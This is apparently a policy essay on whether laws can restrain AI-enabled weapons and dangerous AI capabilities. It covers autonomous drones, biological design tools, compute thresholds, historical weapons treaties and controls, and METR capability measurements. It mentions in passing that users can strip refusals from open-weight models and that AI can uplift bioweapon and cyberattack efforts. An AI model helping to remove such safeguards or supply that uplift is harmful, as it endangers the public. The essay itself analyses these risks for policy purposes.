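# Can legislation restrict dangerous AI weapons and capabilities?

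## The weapons, the capabilities and the kinds of rule

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to operate, or one that someone designed or made with the help of AI. A drone that picks its own targets is one example, and a pathogen assembled with a chatbot's advice would be another. Lawmakers are writing rules for both kinds of weapon and for AI systems that can break into computer networks. This section separates the three, which public debate tends to group as "dangerous AI", because a law works by restraining a person or an organisation, and the party to restrain differs from case to case.

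### Armed forces, private attackers and cyberattacks

Armed forces use AI to find, select and attack targets. Most of the debate concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Writers classify weapons by the operator's role in the decision to attack. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets an operator has chosen. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) calls the first kind semi-autonomous and the second operator-supervised autonomous.

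A small difference in how a target is chosen can determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Under the definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks a particular formation of enemy tanks chosen by its operator, but autonomous if it attacks any tank of a given model, because a type of tank is too general to count as a target that a human selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises the case of a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The definitions leave open whether the drones may then attack the tanks one by one.

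Weapons of this kind have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could already detect and destroy radar emitters without an operator's help. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked people autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is harder to legislate for. Just Security describes it as able to carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The drone's design and operating procedure both reserve that decision for a human, so it reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon although it is technically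 capable of more. A ban on building weapons with that capability would therefore have to cover some that armies now use under human control. A ban on using them without an operator's approval would be hard to verify, because only the army could see whether an operator had approved each target.

A law restricting AI weapons would have to restrain the state that writes it, and that state may have strong reasons not to restrain itself. On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous and robotic systems to all US forces, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

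A private person who wants a biological or chemical weapon might ask a general AI model for instructions, or might use a biological design tool, which is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or proposes sequences or structures. The main policy concern is uplift, which is how much using AI raises the person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with other available help. Because this person has already decided to break the law, much of the legislation applies to others, such as the company that trains the model or the supplier that makes DNA to order. A control point is a step towards a weapon that few actors can avoid and that a law can therefore regulate.

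Lawyers and AI companies use "dangerous capability" for an ability of an AI system that could contribute to mass harm, whether by helping with biological weapons or with cyberattacks. AI systems with dangerous cyber abilities can find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Defenders need much the same ability to find and repair those flaws, so a flat ban would take it from defenders as well as attackers. A cyberattack also doesn't require an ingredient that a supplier could refuse to ship. The law may need to restrain a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or the company that offers the model, and a statute that reaches one of them may miss the others. Rules for military weapons do not fill the gap, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy excludes cyber capabilities.

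### Training, open weights and compute

Laws about dangerous capabilities mostly address companies, and they rely on a few technical terms. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over an enormous body of text or other data. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model's abilities come from training rather than from code written for each one, and developers discover many of them by testing the model afterwards. A statute that told programmers not to add a dangerous ability would therefore not fit how models acquire abilities.

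A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, though each law sets its own legal test. Most frontier developers keep the weights, the model's learned parameters, on their own servers, so they can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it. A user with modest skill can train away its refusals. A legal duty to monitor customers is therefore useful mainly for models kept on the company's servers. To restrict an open-weight model effectively, the law has to act before the weights are published.

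A compute threshold is a legal line based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer used to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would narrowly exclude that model. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have adopted such thresholds because a company can work out the figure before training starts, without anyone having to judge what is dangerous. But the figure doesn't directly measure danger. A biological design tool can fall far below the threshold and still be more useful to a weapon-maker than a large chatbot, and as training methods improve, developers can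 reach the same ability with fewer operations.

### One rule in six forms

A government that wants a human to approve every strike can require this through several legal forms. The form determines who must obey the rule and who can later remove it. The wordings in the last column of the table are illustrations.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it | The strike rule in this form |
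|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone the text covers, the armed forces included | The legislature, by passing another statute; a court may also strike it down | No member of the armed forces shall attack a target that a human has not approved. |
| Agency regulation | An agency, using power that a statute grants | The firms and people whom that statute lets the agency regulate | The agency, by repeating its rule-making procedure, or the legislature | Every arms contractor shall build in a control without which the weapon cannot fire. |
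| Executive order or military directive | A president or the head of a department | Officials and forces under that person's authority | The same office-holder or a successor, with a signature | Commanders shall ensure that an operator approves each strike. |
| Condition on public funding | The legislature or agency that provides the money | Those who accept the money | Whoever set the condition; a recipient escapes it by refusing the money | No laboratory with a defence grant shall develop a weapon that fires without approval. |
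| Treaty | States, by agreement | The states that join | Each state for itself, under the treaty's terms on withdrawal | Each party undertakes never to attack without human approval. |
| Voluntary commitment | A company or other body, for itself | Its maker, and customers who accept it in a contract | Its maker, at any time | We do not supply our model for weapons that strike without human approval. |

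The nearest American rule, Directive 3000.09, is weaker than any of these and is not a statute. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that a human can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

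The directive's legal form limits it further. It binds only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. A president can also have it rewritten at will. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. Under a standard clause, the June memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a person harmed by an official who ignored it could not sue on it.

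Some internal rules have even less authority. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets of "responsible AI" in a memo. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, asked officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects about them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the document was a memo and "not a department instruction". The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The survey does not show whether officials would have followed a firmer instruction more closely.

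Congress is considering a statutory version in the defence authorisation act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US military policy and the usual route for US legislation on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would make the "human judgment" standard law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. It would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not require human approval of each strike. The House version instead tells the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account. This is delegation, in which a legislature gives an agency the power to write and update detailed rules, and it leaves most of the content to the department that the rules would bind.

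A law may also state a policy without ordering anyone to follow it. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section's title begins "Sense of Congress", which marks it as the legislature's opinion rather than an order.

Funding conditions are the main federal tool for synthesis screening, though they have played little part in the argument over autonomous weapons. Screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material is made or shipped. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy only from suppliers that screen, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation,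 objects in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. It wants Congress to cover every supplier by statute and to have the Commerce Department write the binding regulations within a year.

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, under a convention on conventional arms. In 2023 the United Nations secretariat set 2026 as the target for a binding prohibition. The talks had not produced one by July 2026, and Just Security reports that this is partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Even if adopted, a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

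A company's limits on the use of its AI can conflict with what its government wants. Early in 2026, Anthropic, a US frontier developer, clashed with the Pentagon over issues including the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In its introduction to an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations says the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

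### Two simple answers

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the common claim that statutes cannot constrain the making and use of AI-enabled weapons because the technology changes faster than law can adapt. The Senate's text on autonomous weapons gives this claim some support but also complicates it. Two senators introduced the bill behind that text on 8 June 2026, and the committee had adopted most of it by 10 June. Progress stopped when a vote to take up the defence bill failed on 14 July, because Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest at the war with Iran. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that the House and Senate bills both expire if Congress does not enact a final version before 3 January 2027. Executive rules can be late too. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's own order.

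Prosecutors and courts can enforce a new law against a DNA supplier or an AI company, so passing one may solve the problem there. It is much less likely to do so with the armed forces. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, a War on the Rocks commentary from autumn 2026, points out that Congress cannot itself enforce a statute on an executive that refuses to comply. It has to withhold money, hold hearings or impeach. The new Autonomous Warfare Command may be a test case. A new combatant command of this type needs authority from Congress, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planning memo of 30 November allows for Congress passing nothing, by saying that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

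## What it means for a weapons law to work, and what earlier ones achieved

A weapons law can work in at least three senses. People may comply with it, it may change their behaviour, or it may reduce the risk of serious harm. Even a law that courts can enforce may achieve one of these without the others. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons can join a treaty against them and comply fully without changing its plans. If a law stops a company from exporting a product but its foreign customers buy an equivalent from someone else, the law has changed the company's behaviour without reducing the risk.

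### Why quiet years prove little

Compliance with a law is easier to check than its effect on behaviour or risk, because a regulator can count licences, inspections and prosecutions. To show that the law changed behaviour, a researcher has to estimate what people would have done without it. A change in risk is even harder to measure, because attacks that kill large numbers of people are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that the law reduced the risk.

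A period without attacks is weak evidence that a weapons law works. Suppose a country would suffer an attack of the kind the law aims to prevent every 20 years on average, and the law halves the rate to one every 40 years. If attacks occur at random, the chance of a decade without one is about 61% without the law and 78% with it, so a quiet decade is likely either way. As a statistical rule of thumb, *n* years without an attack rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n* a year. Thirty quiet years would therefore still be compatible with a true rate of one attack every ten years. This calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant for thirty years, which is doubtful when technology and the groups that might use it keep changing.

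So most judgments about risk are based on reasoning about how a law would interfere with an attack, and on evidence from more common events, such as abandoned plots, refused orders and early arrests.

### Attempts and chances of success

For attacks by private people, a simple formula organises that reasoning:

expected successes = attempts × chance of success per attempt

A law can reduce the number of attempts by deterring people, usually with the threat of prison. It can reduce the chance of success by denying people the means, for instance by barring suppliers from selling pathogens to anyone without a laboratory. It can also help the police detect preparations and stop an attempt before anyone gets hurt. Detection mostly lowers the chance of success, though it may also deter people who expect to be caught.

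Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 groups would attempt an attack over some period and each had a 2% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, or one success in every five periods. If a law cut the attempts to 5 and the chance of success to 0.5%, the expected number would be 5 × 0.005 = 0.025, or one in every forty. That is an eightfold reduction, because the law halves the number of attempts and cuts each attempt's chance of success to a quarter.

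This treats all attempts as alike, which makes deterrence look more effective than it is. If nine of the ten groups were amateurs with a 0.5% chance each, and the tenth were a capable organisation with a 15.5% chance, the expected number of successes would still be 0.2. But if the threat of prison deterred five of the amateurs, that number would fall only to 0.175. Halving the number of attempts would remove just an eighth of the risk, because the people who were easiest to deter were also the least likely to succeed. A law aimed at the capable group would have to deny it something it needs or help the police find it.

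The formula also leaves out how many people a successful attempt would harm. It does not fit a government's own weapons programme, where the question is whether the state will restrain itself. Treaties are the main legal attempt to secure that restraint.

### Two treaties, one with inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. As far as anyone has shown, the United States complied with it. But the US government had announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969, before the negotiations on the treaty's final text, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision and at most made it harder to reverse.

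The Soviet Union signed the treaty while expanding its programme. The Communist Party leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some were reserve plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a covert military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed 68 people, according to Russian and American researchers cited in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

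The treaty gave members little means of checking one another's compliance. Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the programme to British and US officials. American and British leaders then pressed the Soviet government to close it, as many as fifteen times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg cites Politburo documents proving that he knew of it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. But the talks on access collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Western governments had more success with the civilian parts of the programme, where paying to convert sites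 to peaceful work got them inside and let them confirm what was happening there.

Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme either. Much of it was inside a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Nuclear weapons are easier to look for, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires members without them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards.

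That record shows impressive compliance, but it doesn't establish whether the treaty changed anyone's behaviour. Political scientists have tried to test this statistically. Of 13 quantitative studies that Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that these studies share a difficulty because governments choose whether to join. Some join because they never intended to build a bomb, others join reluctantly under pressure from allies, and a government with nuclear ambitions may inherit membership from its predecessor. All of them have reason to claim they never wanted the weapon. Simply comparing members with non-members therefore can't separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining it.

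Fuhrmann and Lupu also tried to get round this problem, in a paper published in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and matched country-years (one country in one year) that were very similar except that one country belonged to the treaty and the other did not. They then ran a regression on the matched pairs and estimated that the probability of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those rates held steady, a non-member would have about a 50% chance of starting a programme within ten years, and a member about 11%.

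The main criticism is that matching works only on what researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants a bomb hides the evidence, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ in how much they want one. The study acknowledges this, and its tests suggest that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and governments conceal when they begin and end, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings of such a study. CSIS calls the paper the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. That seems right. The study makes it more likely than not that the treaty held some governments back, but its exact figures are much less certain than the direction of the effect.

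### Laws that followed attacks and near misses

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the attack killed 13 passengers and injured more than 5,800 people. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after 25 years of illness.

Japan had no law against making chemical weapons at the time of the attack (Smith, 1995, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism*). Within about a month, it passed two. The first, dated 5 April in the official Japanese Law Translation database, bans the manufacture, possession and transfer of chemical weapons. Japan needed this law anyway to join the international convention on chemical weapons. The second, the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995), was a direct response to the attack.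 It criminalized producing, importing, possessing or using sarin and similar substances, as well as holding chemicals or equipment in order to make them.

Victor Sidel, a physician writing alongside Smith, thought such a law might well have prevented the attack if Japan had passed it a few years earlier. Sarin had already killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, and Sidel argued that police found it difficult to investigate in depth because producing the substance was not an offence. Here, a production ban works by giving police grounds to enter a building and find a weapon before anyone has used it.

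The cult's earlier record makes the lack of a sarin law look less decisive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a US staff study, lists kidnappings, burglaries and murders going back to 1989, all of which were already crimes. Japanese experts told the staff that official inaction had led the cult to think itself invincible. Two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, a strange odour spread from the area of the cult's compound. The police came, but the cult refused to let them in, and they did not pursue the matter. A sarin law would have given the police another reason to insist, but they already had several and had not acted on them.

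Even so, modest enforcement had some effect. CNAS (2011), another Washington think tank, called the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action had led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. An incomplete investigation can also prompt the attack it was meant to prevent. US Senate staff learned that the cult's leaders had planned the subway attack to disrupt the investigation after discovering that the police were about to raid them.

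The new statute also did not deter the members who remained free. It took effect on 1 May, and on 5 May the cult left a cyanide device in a Tokyo station. Four more followed in July, but none of the five released its gas. By September the police had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 followers, on charges that ranged from murder to traffic offences. These raids and arrests relied mostly on older laws, and they did far more to break up the cult than the sarin act could have done by itself.

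Aum Shinrikyo also tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax before it turned to sarin. *Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese Law on Bioterrorism* (Sugishima, 2003) attributes the failures to technical difficulties the followers could not overcome. No law denied them the means, and prosecutors never charged anyone for the attempts. Even with about a billion dollars in assets, the cult had a low chance of success because the biology was difficult. If AI makes the biology easier, a country that has unknowingly relied on that difficulty will get less protection from its laws than their record suggests.

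US controls on pathogens grew out of a case in which nobody was hurt. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a company that supplies microbes to laboratories. The supplier grew suspicious when he telephoned to ask where they were, and the police recovered the vials from the glove compartment of his car. Burnham (1999), head of the FBI's domestic terrorism section, told Congress in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* that Harris had broken no law by possessing plague or keeping it in his car. His offence was fraudulently using a laboratory registration number to order it. The government's own history, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, describes the bacteria as "illegally obtained", which is true only in this narrow sense. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received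 18 months' probation (The Spokesman-Review, *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*).

Congress responded in 1996 with a law regulating transfers of pathogens. From April 1997, anyone who wanted to send or receive a listed pathogen had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which could inspect the applicant's premises. This closed the route that Harris had used. But the law did not make possession an offence, and Burnham described several cases that it therefore did not cover. Canadian customs officers found Thomas Lavy crossing the border with guns, $98,000 in cash and a container of the poison ricin. Possessing the ricin did not in itself violate US federal law. Four members of an extremist group who had made ricin at home went to prison only because the FBI could prove that they planned to kill a US marshal with it.

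The transfer rules could not have stopped these people from getting ricin, because it comes from castor beans and registration restrains only buyers who need a culture collection. A ban on possession also covers people who extract a poison from a plant, but the police can enforce it only after they find those people.

The FBI's figures also show that case counts are a poor measure of risk. It opened 37 cases involving weapons of mass destruction in 1996, 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998, an almost fivefold rise in the two years after Congress passed the statute. Most of the later cases were threats to release anthrax, usually hoaxes, so the rise doesn't show that the law failed. The number of such threats responds to publicity and, it seems, to punishment. After two people were arrested in California for making them, the number across the state dropped at once. This is about as clear a sign of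 deterrence as this history offers, but people who make telephone threats may be much easier to deter than people who make weapons.

Congress dealt with possession only after someone posted letters containing anthrax in autumn 2001, making 22 people ill and killing five of them. It then moved quickly, as Brickley describes in *New Antiterrorism Tenets Trouble Scientists*. The Patriot Act added criminal penalties within weeks, and a second statute on laboratories followed about seven months later. The resulting rules, in force from February 2003, cover the possession and use of listed agents as well as their transfer. Since 2012, the most dangerous agents have been subject to extra security requirements.

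These rules probably would not have prevented the attack that prompted them. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him. His job gave him authorised access to anthrax. Licensing keeps out people without a laboratory, such as Harris, but admits qualified insiders, whose chance of success in the formula is far higher.

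### Code and gun designs that anyone can copy

Two other American efforts tried to control information rather than physical things like pathogens and nerve agents, so they are the closest precedents for a law on AI models.

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. It wanted to keep foreign governments and criminals from using codes that American intelligence agencies could not break. Large companies complied. Netscape distributed its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. Each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the export version was weaker by a factor of 2⁸⁸. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took about eight days to break a message encrypted with the export version.

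Individuals were harder to control than companies. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, so a reader abroad could buy it, scan the pages and turn them back into software. The Clinton administration loosened the controls in 1996 and removed most of the rest in January 2000.

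The controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial products for some years, and an intelligence agency might call that a success, though determined foreign users could still get strong encryption during that time. The policy also left a security risk that outlasted it. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had lifted most of the restrictions, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption once approved for export, and that an attacker could force a visitor's connection to use it.

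Printed guns followed a similar course. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted the design files for a pistol that a person could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. The State Department cited arms export rules and told the group to take the files down. The group complied within days, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies kept circulating on other sites. The only party the government could order to remove the files had fully complied, with very little effect on who could get them.

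Laws on the gun itself have done somewhat better than laws on the design. Japan allows private citizens almost no handguns, and in 2014 a court there sentenced Yoshitomo Imura to two years in prison for making them with a 3D printer. He had posted video of his work online, so a more discreet maker might have escaped notice. Police found no ammunition for the guns. A printer can't produce cartridges, so a country that controls their sale can still limit the use of printed guns after the designs have spread. US federal rules instead regulate companies that sell kits for assembling guns at home. Since 2022 many of those sellers have had to add serial numbers and check their buyers' backgrounds, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025. People who download a file and print the parts for personal use avoid these requirements because they don't buy from such sellers.

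### The conditions for success, and how AI compares

Four conditions recur in the cases where a law had some effect: only a few suppliers controlled something that weapon-makers needed, the material was visible enough to find, the governments concerned wanted the law to succeed, and some institution had the power to inspect. The table shows how AI compares on each condition.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it was missing | AI |
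|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Nuclear fuel technology; culture collections that sell pathogens | Encryption software; castor beans; gun designs | Holds for training the most capable models. Fails for small biological design tools and for weights that a developer has published. |
| Visible material | Uranium and plutonium, and the plants that make them | Soviet biological laboratories; software | Holds in part. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a copy of a model fits on a few disks. |
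| Willing states | Most NPT members | The Soviet Union | Depends on the weapon. Governments want to stop private biological attacks and are reluctant to limit their own armed forces. |
| An inspecting body | The IAEA; the CDC for American laboratories | The Biological Weapons Convention | No worldwide agency can inspect AI developers or military software as the IAEA inspects reactors. |

A handful of cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The IAEA, for example, works because there is material to measure and because governments agreed to create it. In the 1995 collection with Smith and Sidel, the physician Meryl Nass wrote that satellites can detect the large factories that nuclear material requires, but that people can make chemical and biological weapons in basements. She concluded that even the tightest controls on chemical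 and biological weapons would be inadequate and that governments had to abolish the weapons altogether. But the Soviet case counts against relying on abolition without inspection, because Soviet leaders violated a treaty that was already a complete ban.

AI is unusual in that the same model can meet most of the conditions for an effective weapons law one day and almost none the next. While a frontier developer is training a model, regulators are dealing with one identifiable company and a very large building full of specialised chips, which is more like a nuclear plant than a basement. Once the developer publishes the weights, regulators are in the position of the State Department in 2013, when it ordered the removal of 3D-printed gun files that people had already copied. The encryption controls at least somewhat delayed companies that had products to sell. A law that acted before publication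 might cause a longer delay, but only until a developer in another country released a comparable model. How long that takes depends on states that the legislature does not govern.

Someone who makes a biological weapon with an AI model's help still has to obtain a pathogen or the DNA to build one. AI raises the chance that each attempt succeeds, and perhaps the number of attempts, but it doesn't remove the suppliers, and earlier laws worked mostly by regulating suppliers. The experience with ricin is a warning that this holds only for agents whose ingredients come from a supplier that the law can regulate.

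Autonomous weapons meet these conditions least well. Many firms can make a small drone, the states that would have to accept a restriction are the ones buying the weapons, and the feature the law would restrict is in the software. An inspector can weigh a stock of plutonium and return a year later to check whether any is missing. But if a drone can be set to attack with or without an operator's approval, the inspector would find the same airframe, camera and explosive under either setting, and the army could change the setting after the inspector left.

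## Whether legislation is too slow for AI

An army that changes a drone's settings after an inspector leaves is an extreme case of the pacing problem. The argument that this problem makes legislation useless against dangerous AI has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities advance within months.
2. Statutes take years.
3. A statute has to describe a technology in order to restrict it.
4. A rule with an outdated description no longer constrains anyone.

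If all four assumptions were true, then by the time a statute took effect, nobody would still be using the models it described, and it would restrict nothing. Capabilities do advance quickly, at least in software, and some legislatures are slow. The weakest assumption is that a law has to describe the technology it restricts.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society could easily control a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control gets harder because people and institutions arrange their lives and businesses around the technology and then defend it.

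Even a legislature that could pass a law in one day would face this dilemma, because it would still have to choose between acting before the evidence arrived and acting after the technology had spread. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, added the comparison of speeds in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). He contrasted exponential growth in computing and DNA synthesis with the pace of legislatures, agencies and courts, which he argued had become slower in recent decades. Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume gives privacy rules as an example. Regulators often write them around "a snapshot of a technology", and companies soon adopt practices that the wording doesn't cover.

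*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies controlled many risks from new technology. They could often do so because the new technology caused harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Regulators usually acted late (millions of polluting cars were already on the road, for instance) but then caught up.

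It is good enough for legislation to catch up later only if the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible, as the article acknowledges. A pathogen designed with AI still spreads and kills in ways that doctors understand, which helps lawmakers decide what to control. But a single release could do most of its damage before any legislature met. The article also counts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and the capabilities of general AI models fit that description well.

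### How fast capabilities grow

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes with a given probability. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, times them, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

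chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *b* = 1, the model's chance of success is at least 80% only on tasks that take a human 3 hours or less. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work by itself. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

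METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the recent values. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons. From its own measurements, the institute estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. By May, newer models were exceeding that trend.

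These measurements become unreliable at long time horizons, which matter most for the argument. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against relying on any value above 16 hours. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Once a model solves many of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizon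 by up to 35% or double the 80% horizon.

The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR (2026) applied the method to tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model's programming ability therefore doesn't show how useful it would be to someone planning a poisoning.

Even in programming, models seem much less impressive at work than on benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty instructions and tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also found that OpenAI's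 internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

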